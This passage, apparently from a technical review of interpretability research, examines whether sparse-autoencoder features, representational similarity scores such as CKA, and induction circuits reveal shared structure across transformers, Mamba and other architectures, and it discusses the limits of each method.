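Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared middle-layer features from Mamba-130M, a state-space model, and Pythia-70M, a transformer. They classed 99.98 percent of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature. They matched features on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, ignoring how strongly each fired and measuring Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

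This percentage depends on the overlap threshold. Nagaraj and colleagues chose 0.35 after seeing that the best overlaps for all 12,288 Mamba features lay between 0.23 and 0.41. Even the best-matched pair therefore disagreed on more than half of the tokens that activated either feature. The study has no chance baseline, although chance overlap can be high for features that fire often. If two unrelated features each fired on a random half of all tokens, both would fire on a quarter of the tokens and at least one would fire on three-quarters, giving an overlap of 0.33.

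The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. A larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more possible partners. The study also found a Mamba feature that responded to web addresses, hyphens in school grades, capital letters in Spanish text and times in tables, while its Pythia partner responded only to the times. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details, but they acknowledge that the small dictionary could also cause this by forcing several meanings into one feature. Wang and colleagues' comparison is much better evidence because it used dictionaries of equal size and several baselines.

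### Two SAEs trained on one model

The main objection to all these comparisons is that SAEs don't reliably find the same features even in a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of their features. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42 percent.

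Paulo and Belrose compared the features' weights, not their activations. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. They paired the features one to one to make the encoder vectors as similar as possible overall, then did the same for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, which means the vectors were no more than about 45 degrees apart.

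The 30 percent is the share of features that pass a threshold, so it is not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 0.81, which is an average correlation across SAE seeds. Two features can also fire on mostly the same tokens even if their vectors are more than 45 degrees apart. The type of SAE matters too. Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs and found them less consistent than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the kind in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. When Wang and colleagues switched to TopK SAEs, their score across SAE seeds fell from 0.806 to 0.726.

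Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Agreement between SAEs also fell as their dictionaries grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

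A missing match is weak evidence that two models represent different properties. If a Pythia feature has no match in Mamba, Mamba may still represent the same property, and the SAE trained on it may have missed it. A second SAE trained on Pythia might have missed it too.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the inconsistency is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in no more than 5 percent.

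Gerasimov and colleagues removed either stable or unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much its predictions worsened. Unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones, so they removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still did far more damage. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, such as "tro" at the start of a word, while stable features more often represented phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

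The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. One explanation is that the region is fixed and each SAE divides it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen, using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs located a similar region in each run. Because the 20 directions lie in only two dimensions, many different sets of directions describe the data about equally well.

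If the same holds in real models, some features that seem missing from a second SAE are present in a different form. That would help explain why Lan and colleagues found similar spaces even though the individual features differed. But the unstable features in GPT-2 occupy far more than the two dimensions of a plane. By one measure, they take up around 60 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

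Their main result may not extend to Paulo and Belrose's largest model, because they tested only GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In most settings, under 15 percent of features were unstable, but in one layer of Pythia-160M the share rose from 6 percent with 16,384 features to 47 percent with 65,536. Another limitation is that many features, about two-fifths of the dictionary in the main experiment, are neither stable nor unstable by these definitions.

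Choosing a different SAE can improve stability but worsen reconstruction. With a ReLU SAE of similar sparsity, 81 percent of features were stable and only 0.3 percent were unstable, but the SAE explained 83 percent of the variation in GPT-2's activations instead of 89 percent. Two SAEs that agree more closely therefore don't necessarily describe the model better.

### Whether more data makes SAEs agree

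Too little training might explain only some of the inconsistent features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features fell as they trained on more text but levelled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature, a variant of the TopK SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B shared 2 percent of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but most of their features were still not shared with it, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another SAE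 would contain the same features.

These percentages may even be too high for SAEs trained from different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the data has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features, and that training finds it. If either assumption fails, more data cannot make up for it. The first assumption is a version of the uniqueness conditions for sparse dictionaries, and it may fail in the region of unstable features in GPT-2.

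In one example, the one-to-one procedure paired a feature for medical topics, such as cancer, with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Encoder and decoder matching gave the same pair, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Any procedure that must give every feature a partner will produce such pairs, so when the similarity is moderate, researchers need to check what the two features respond to.

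### Whether an SAE could reveal a model without sparse features

The inconsistency of SAEs mostly makes models look less alike than they are, but circularity can make them look more alike. Even if a new architecture didn't represent information as sparse directions, researchers could still train an SAE on it, label the features and look for matches in Pythia. SAE matching is a fair test of universality only if some part of the procedure fails when the model lacks sparse features.

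A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so it provides a rough test of the usual checks on SAEs. Some of these checks give nearly the same results for random and trained models. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with everything except the token embeddings randomised. The SAEs explained an average of 75 percent of the variation in the trained model and 71 percent in the random one. Automatic interpretation is also unreliable as a check. Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of features from a random GPT-2 were still good predictors of when those features would fire.

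Wang and colleagues' baseline uses a random SAE, so it shows that the matches are not due to the number of candidates or to sparsity alone, but not what would happen with an SAE properly trained on an untrained model. Such a model still receives the same tokens as Pythia, and its SAE might well produce features for common tokens that match Pythia's. The missing control is to repeat the whole procedure with an untrained Mamba. If many single-token features still had good matches, those matches would reflect the text and the SAE more than anything the models had learned.

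Stability across SAE seeds is a better check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, while the trained GPT-2 kept a large group of stable features across a wide range of thresholds. The SAE's form alone therefore does not produce stable features, and training gives the model some structure that SAEs find repeatedly. This is the strongest reply to the charge of circularity, although it compares SAEs trained on the same model, not features matched across models.

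But a random network is an extreme case. A new architecture would more likely represent some information as sparse directions and some in other ways, such as the closed loop for curve orientation in InceptionV1. An SAE has to cover a loop with several separate directions, which may differ between runs. The features would then vary while the region they cover stayed the same, which is what Gerasimov and colleagues observed. This kind of instability could be a sign that the SAE's form doesn't suit part of the model. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the 20 artificial features in a plane produced the same pattern even though they really were sparse features.

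A match between SAE features can also mislead. Suppose two models both represent orientation as a loop, and their SAEs happen to divide it at the same points, perhaps because some orientations are more common in the data. The SAE features would then match closely, although neither model represents those orientations as separate features. The match would correctly indicate that both models carry information about orientation, but the division into features would come from the SAEs.

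A feature match between a transformer and Mamba is good evidence that both models hold information that distinguishes the same tokens. It is weaker evidence that they divide this information into the same units, and it doesn't show that either model uses the information. Showing that would take causal evidence, which Wang and colleagues gathered for Mamba's induction circuit, but they matched SAE features by correlation alone.

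Before matching features between a new architecture and another model, a researcher could check the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by training several from different seeds on the new model and several more on an untrained copy. If no more features recurred across seeds in the trained model than in the untrained one, a high matching score with Pythia would be no reason to trust the SAEs.

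## Similarity of whole representations

Researchers can also compare two networks without matching individual neurons or features, by measuring whether texts or images that lie close together in one network's representations also lie close together in the other's. This method needs no SAE and works on any architecture that turns inputs into vectors. However, a high similarity score is hard to interpret, because even untrained networks can produce one.

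### Comparing arrangements

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what became the standard score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose that X holds one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and Y holds the other network's activations on the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average,

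CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but a comparison of inputs gives the same number: take the inner product of every pair of inputs in each network, multiply the two networks' values for each pair, and add up the results. CKA is therefore high when the pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

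A small example shows that rotation makes no difference:

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| B | (−5, 0) | (−3, −4) |
| C | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| D | (0, −5) | (4, −3) |

The second network has the same four points, rotated by about 53 degrees. The entries of YᵀX are 30, −40, 40 and 30, and their squares sum to 5,000. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 50s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the denominator is also 5,000 and CKA is exactly 1. If the second network had instead stretched the first network's points by tripling their second coordinate, CKA would fall to 0.78.

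Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many neurons as inputs, provided the inputs are linearly independent. This is why their score, CKA, does not ignore all such maps. Given a layer in one convolutional network, CKA identified the corresponding layer in a copy trained from another seed 99.3 percent of the time, while the best version of SVCCA did so 15.1 percent of the time. CKA also found sensible correspondences between networks with and without residual connections.

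CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two networks share a direction with a variance of 10, and each also has a private direction with a variance of 1. Their CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though they share nothing else. A private direction could determine whether a model refuses a request and still barely affect the score.

The main alternative is nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.

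### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could do well, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap between representations within each group. The more capable models had more similar representations.

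Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the matching captions. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per list, that is between one and two in common on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

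They suggested three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks:** Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so models that learn to do more have fewer options.
- **Large capacity:** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, whatever their architecture.
- **A bias towards simple solutions:** Large networks could fit the same data in many ways, but training favours simple ones.

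A piece of mathematics shows how different kinds of data could lead to the same representation. Some models learn by predicting whether two observations occurred close together. Under ideal conditions, the inner product of two observations a and b in such a model becomes

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and sentences, so both kinds of model learn the same inner products. Real images and sentences don't correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph.

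More recent work suggests that capacity matters less than the hypothesis implies. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters using an objective other than next-token prediction. Its alignment with vision models was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. The encoder learned from text that accompanied images on the web, which may explain part of its advantage.

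Huh and colleagues also mention that models may converge partly because AI researchers share goals and hardware, and so build similar systems. Convergence of this kind might not carry over to a new architecture.

### Chance agreement and the number of images

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on CKA without being more alike. Wider layers score higher even when they contain only independent random noise. With d neurons per layer and n inputs, the CKA of two such layers is about d/(n + d), which for 1,024 inputs is around 0.5 with 1,024 neurons and 0.8 with 4,096. Deeper models also have more chances for a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result.

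To correct the scores, they shuffle one model's inputs so that captions no longer match their images. They repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many such shuffles and find the score τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceed. A raw score s from the unshuffled data then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

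Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as Huh and colleagues had. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Nearest-neighbour overlap barely changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

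Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether these neighbours are really close. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images are the nearest 1 percent, and in so small a collection a picture of a car may have no very similar picture to be near. They enlarged the collection to as many as 15 million images with captions:

| Neighbours per list | Overlap with 1,024 images | Overlap with 15 million images |
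|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With more images, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Overlap stayed stable when the lists grew with the collection, always holding the nearest 1 percent. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the metric did not cause the drop.

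Koepke and colleagues also used 55 models to check whether alignment still rises as language models improve. Newer models did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly held on two older tests that are closer to plain text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are informative enough, so this part of the dispute is not settled. Both papers report that alignment between vision and language models remains far below alignment between two models of the same kind.

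The two critiques are compatible. Gröger and colleagues showed that the agreement on neighbours is not due to chance, and Koepke and colleagues showed that it is coarse. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the original hypothesis predicts the strongest kind of agreement but is supported by evidence of one of the weakest kinds.

Agreement between images and text is a harder test than most new architectures would face. A state-space or diffusion language model would still process text, so comparisons between language models are more relevant. Koepke and colleagues found much closer agreement in this case. They gave six language models long descriptions of photographs and compared how the models ranked the distances between descriptions of the same kind of object. The correlations between models from different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. However,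 models given the same text might agree for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang studied how similar models' representations are and what the models do with them. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Most of the analysis covers all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, and they used the two largest as a check.

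Usama and Chang split each model at its "decision" layer, the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. This split produced the CKA scores already mentioned, 0.875 for earlier layers and 0.274 for later ones. The score fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but differ in how they reach answers. They expect interpretability findings about early processing to generalise across architectures, but not findings about reasoning in later layers.

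Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). The gap was clear for science and misconceptions but almost absent for common sense. In mathematics it was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

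The drop to 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison of layers by depth, instead of by their position relative to the decision layer. In that comparison, deep layers had a CKA of 0.917. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The dividing line may fall in an odd place in some models, or the two analyses may average over different layers. Until that is clear, 0.274 is weak evidence that later computation differs, and it cannot show what would happen in a new architecture because all the models were transformers.

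### Untrained networks are more alike

The study's most important result comes from a control in which Usama and Chang gave the models random weights. These untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. With only 800 inputs and thousands of neurons, width alone could inflate CKA, but it would hardly affect nearest-neighbour overlap, so the result is probably not just an artefact of width.

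One likely explanation is that networks with random weights scramble their inputs but tend to preserve which ones are alike. Two problems that share many words start out similar, and each random network preserves some of that similarity. The networks' representations are then similar because they process the same text with similar architectures, even though they have learned nothing about it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that a representation combines a model with its input data, so the model alone is unlikely to explain why representations are similar.

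A high CKA between two trained models is therefore not evidence that training made them converge. If untrained models score 0.864, a score of 0.875 for early layers could have arisen without any learning. The shuffling test of Gröger and colleagues does not solve this problem, because it only tests whether agreement exceeds chance, and two untrained networks given the same text would easily pass. Comparisons between images and captions are less affected by this problem, since raw pixels and words have little similarity for an untrained network to preserve.

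Usama and Chang go further, arguing that training makes models less similar, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts. The averages are consistent with that but do not rule out learned convergence. Training may replace similarities based on shared words with similarities based on meaning. Two trained models could then have much in common that no untrained model represents, yet still get a lower similarity score than untrained models do. Kornblith and colleagues found signs of this in image networks. Networks trained on two different sets of photographs had similar early layers but were much less similar to untrained networks. A fairer test would remove from both models the similarity already present in the input, then compare what remains.

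### Two weak results in the same study

Usama and Chang also argue that the information that models share has little effect on their answers. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model, where it was right 66 percent of the time. They compare this mainly with 55 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. The probe's advantage over that guess is about three percentage points, though it beat this baseline in 78 of the 91 model pairs.

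They then removed the directions that the probe relied on, and only 1.5 percent of answers changed. This test used just five of the 800 problems, because it required problems that all 14 models had solved. With a looser requirement and 224 eligible problems, 5.5 percent of answers changed. Shared representations could still affect the models' answers despite these small changes. A probe that barely beats guessing relies on directions that contain little information about correctness, so removing them should have little effect. A model can also work out an answer without representing whether it will be right.

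The other doubtful result concerns attention. Usama and Chang switched off attention heads one at a time in six models and recorded the largest share of answers that any single head changed:

| Model | Attention type, according to Usama and Chang | Largest effect of one head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | 46.7% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
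| Qwen-2.5-3B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |

They conclude that the two types of attention distribute computation differently, and that findings from multi-head models may not transfer to the grouped-query models now common. But the labels for the Qwen models appear to be wrong. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) lists the same two sizes of Qwen 2.5 as grouped-query models, and *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes the Qwen 2.5 family the same way. Papers do mislabel attention types. *Negative Before Positive* lists a small Llama 3.2 model as multi-head, whereas *PeekKV* (2026) names Llama 3 among the grouped-query models. The number of key and value heads in each model's published configuration would show which label is right, and is worth checking before relying on the contrast.

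If the Qwen models use grouped-query attention, the pattern disappears, because grouped-query models would then have both the largest effect in the table and the two smallest. The pattern was already doubtful, since each test used only 30 problems and reported the maximum over many heads. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of one paper. *Architecture, Not Scale* found circuits concentrated in one or two heads under grouped-query attention, so removing one of those heads should do more damage, not less.

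### Robust networks

A different proposal is that networks become more alike when training constrains them more. Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training makes a network more robust to such changes by adding altered images to its training data. In 2022, Jones and colleagues reported that robust networks with different architectures had very similar representations, and suggested that training one is in effect training them all. If so, a researcher could learn about other robust networks by studying one.

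Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this with CKA and three other similarity measures, and added two datasets. On the full ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour similarity was significantly related to robustness, so the original result depended on the data.

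As robustness increased, pairs of networks also became less likely to give a photograph the same label. On the full ImageNet collection, representations were more similar, by three of the four measures, for photographs that two networks labeled differently than for those they labeled the same.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the networks' final layers, which turn the representation into a class. When they replaced these with newly trained linear layers, the robust networks agreed more often, though they were somewhat less accurate. The representations could support similar answers, but the original final layers had used them differently.

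Robustness had a more consistent effect on which parts of an image the networks relied on. Klabunde and colleagues altered a photograph of one thing, such as a dog, until a network represented it almost as it would a photograph of a fish. The altered image contained only the fish features that this network used, so a network that relied on other features would not represent it as a fish. On all three datasets, more robust networks responded more similarly to one another's altered images. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than CKA on ordinary photographs, where fins and scales usually appear together, so two networks could have similar representations even if one relied on fins and the other on scales.

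### Shared geometry and shared computation

Two networks with similar geometry arrange inputs alike at one point, but they may compute that arrangement differently and use it differently in later layers. The final layers of the robust networks, for example, used different parts of the same arrangement. Braun and colleagues proved that function and representation can vary independently, so even a perfect similarity score would not show that two networks process inputs in the same way.

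Some methods need only the geometry of a model's representations. Distances are enough to find the training examples closest to a given input, or to flag inputs that lie far from familiar ones. Researchers can also retrain a linear probe on any architecture whose activations contain a direction that separates two kinds of input. If two models' geometries differ only by a linear map, researchers may be able to transfer a fitted probe from one to the other. An SAE also depends on geometry, since rotating all the activations would rotate its dictionary. But it needs more detail than these similarity scores provide, because two models can represent broad categories similarly and differ in the fine structure that an SAE is meant to describe.

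Other methods depend on how the network uses its representations. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, works only if later layers respond to that direction. Circuit analysis requires knowing which components write the information and which read it. For these methods, a high similarity score on a new architecture would suggest where to look, but researchers would still have to intervene in the network to test whether the methods work.

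## Induction circuits in transformers, state-space models and diffusion models

Researchers have compared computation across architectures directly by studying one circuit, induction, in transformers, Mamba and diffusion language models. Given the sequence "A B … A", a model that performs induction predicts B because B followed the earlier A. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test it on random sequences, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

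### Two attention heads

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the residual stream at "Dursley" initially holds no information about the word before it. A transformer can add this information in one layer and use it in another:

1. A previous-token head attends from "Dursley" to "Mrs" and records, in the stream at "Dursley", that the preceding token was "Mrs".
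2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" searches for a position whose preceding token was "Mrs". It finds "Dursley", attends to it and raises its probability as the next token.

If xᵢ is the token at position i, an ideal induction head at position i attends to an earlier position j where xⱼ₋₁ = xᵢ, and copies xⱼ. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the induction head finds j using the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

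Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that would come next in the repetition and raised that token's score. More than one circuit can satisfy this behavioural definition. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a different mechanism. When "Mrs" appears again after an earlier "Mrs Dursley", an early head finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position into the residual stream at the second. A later head shifts this position forward by one and attends there. Unlike the usual induction circuit, this one never marks "Dursley" with the word before it. The transformers they trained themselves could not use this mechanism, because those models did not add positions to the residual stream.

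The standard circuit also varies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced a statistical induction head, which computes from the context how often each state has followed the current one. Information from the first attention layer passed through an MLP before reaching the second, instead of going directly from one head to the other.

### Causal and correlational evidence

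Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers to find out how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Some of the transformers had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the six "full-scale" models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In models with more than one layer, this ability appeared abruptly early in training. The gap in loss between the two positions rose from under 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. The one-layer model developed neither the ability nor the heads. The change caused a visible bump in the training loss and made a few predictions worse. For example, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a text where "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice.

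The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key, the vector that determines which searches will find it, with the previous token's key:

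k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s to a value between 0 and 1. Blending replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough for induction. As predicted, one-layer models with blended keys showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than they did without blending.

They also removed heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They had no such results for the full-scale models, where they also had only about 15 snapshots of training to compare. They rated their own evidence as follows:

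| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible but don't show how large that role is.

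*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with strong induction behaviour in all eight small open models it tested. These heads scored from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top induction head reduced copying from context, but removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it at least as much. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. Induction heads are therefore part of the copying mechanism in these models, but perhaps not the largest part.

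### Other heads, longer training and larger models

Retrieval heads, a related type of attention head, copy a fact from far back in a long text when the model has to answer a question about it. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found them in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where they made up 4 to 9 percent of all heads. In OLMo-2, removing the 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy at finding a hidden passphrase from 100 percent to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. A similar test on Qwen2.5 showed the same contrast.

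Retrieval heads had larger query weights than other heads in OLMo-2 but smaller ones in Qwen2.5. The sets of retrieval heads identified by two different methods overlapped by only 22 percent in Qwen2.5 and 47 percent in OLMo-2. The evidence that these models contain retrieval heads is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of them.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested whether circuits survive further training. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens, on four simple tasks. The best understood is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit has three stages:

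1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Individual attention heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began moving names after 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head took over from the main successor head, which raises the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Performance and the three stages stayed stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues found that the share of the relevant effect passing through each stage generally stayed above 50 percent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

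The circuits differed somewhat between models. Pythia-160M's had no duplicate-token heads, though the larger models' did. Copy-suppression heads helped Pythia with this task, but in the circuit that researchers first described in GPT-2, they hurt performance by lowering the correct name's score. So a type of head can recur across models but have the opposite effect. Larger models also used more components for the same task.

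These results suggest that a description of a circuit's stages stays accurate for longer than a list of its heads. But all the models came from one family, with the same architecture and training data, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

### Mamba stores the pair one token late

Mamba has no attention heads, but each layer moves information between tokens in two ways. A short convolution mixes each token with the three before it, and a state carries information over longer distances:

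cᵢ = σ(conv(uᵢ, uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₂, uᵢ₋₃))
hᵢ = a(cᵢ)·hᵢ₋₁ + b(cᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the input at token i, hᵢ is the state, and a and b control how much of the old state to keep and what to add. The convolution can combine neighbouring tokens much as the blended keys of Olsson and colleagues do.

Wang and colleagues, who matched SAE features between Pythia and Mamba, also traced induction in Mamba-130M. They used path patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on an altered input and lets the change spread only along chosen paths. If replacing an activation lowers the score of B, the model was using it to predict B. They tested 128 random sequences at each of five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens. The state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect, so they worked backwards from there:

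| What they replaced in layer 17 | Change in the score of B |
|---|---|
| The state just before the second A | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| What the convolution passes to the state at A or at B | About 0 |
| What it passes to the state at the token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| The convolution's input at B, taken from a sequence with a different B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| The convolution's input at A, taken from a sequence with a different A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

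The convolution combines A and B, and the result enters the state at the token after B. When the second A arrives, the model uses it to look up B in the state. The convolution could have combined the pair one token earlier, at B itself, and Wang and colleagues don't know why it doesn't. They saw the same delay in an early study of indirect object identification.

They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative. Their account may also omit a contribution from layer 12. At the two longest distances, replacing the state in that layer lowered the score of B by about 2, more than the effect of layer 20, the only other layer they mention as contributing.

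### How researchers missed induction in Mamba

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) initially reached the opposite conclusion. They trained small models of seven architectures on associative recall. In a typical input, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the first four letters are keys, each followed by its value, and the final C is the query. The answer is 3, the value that followed C.

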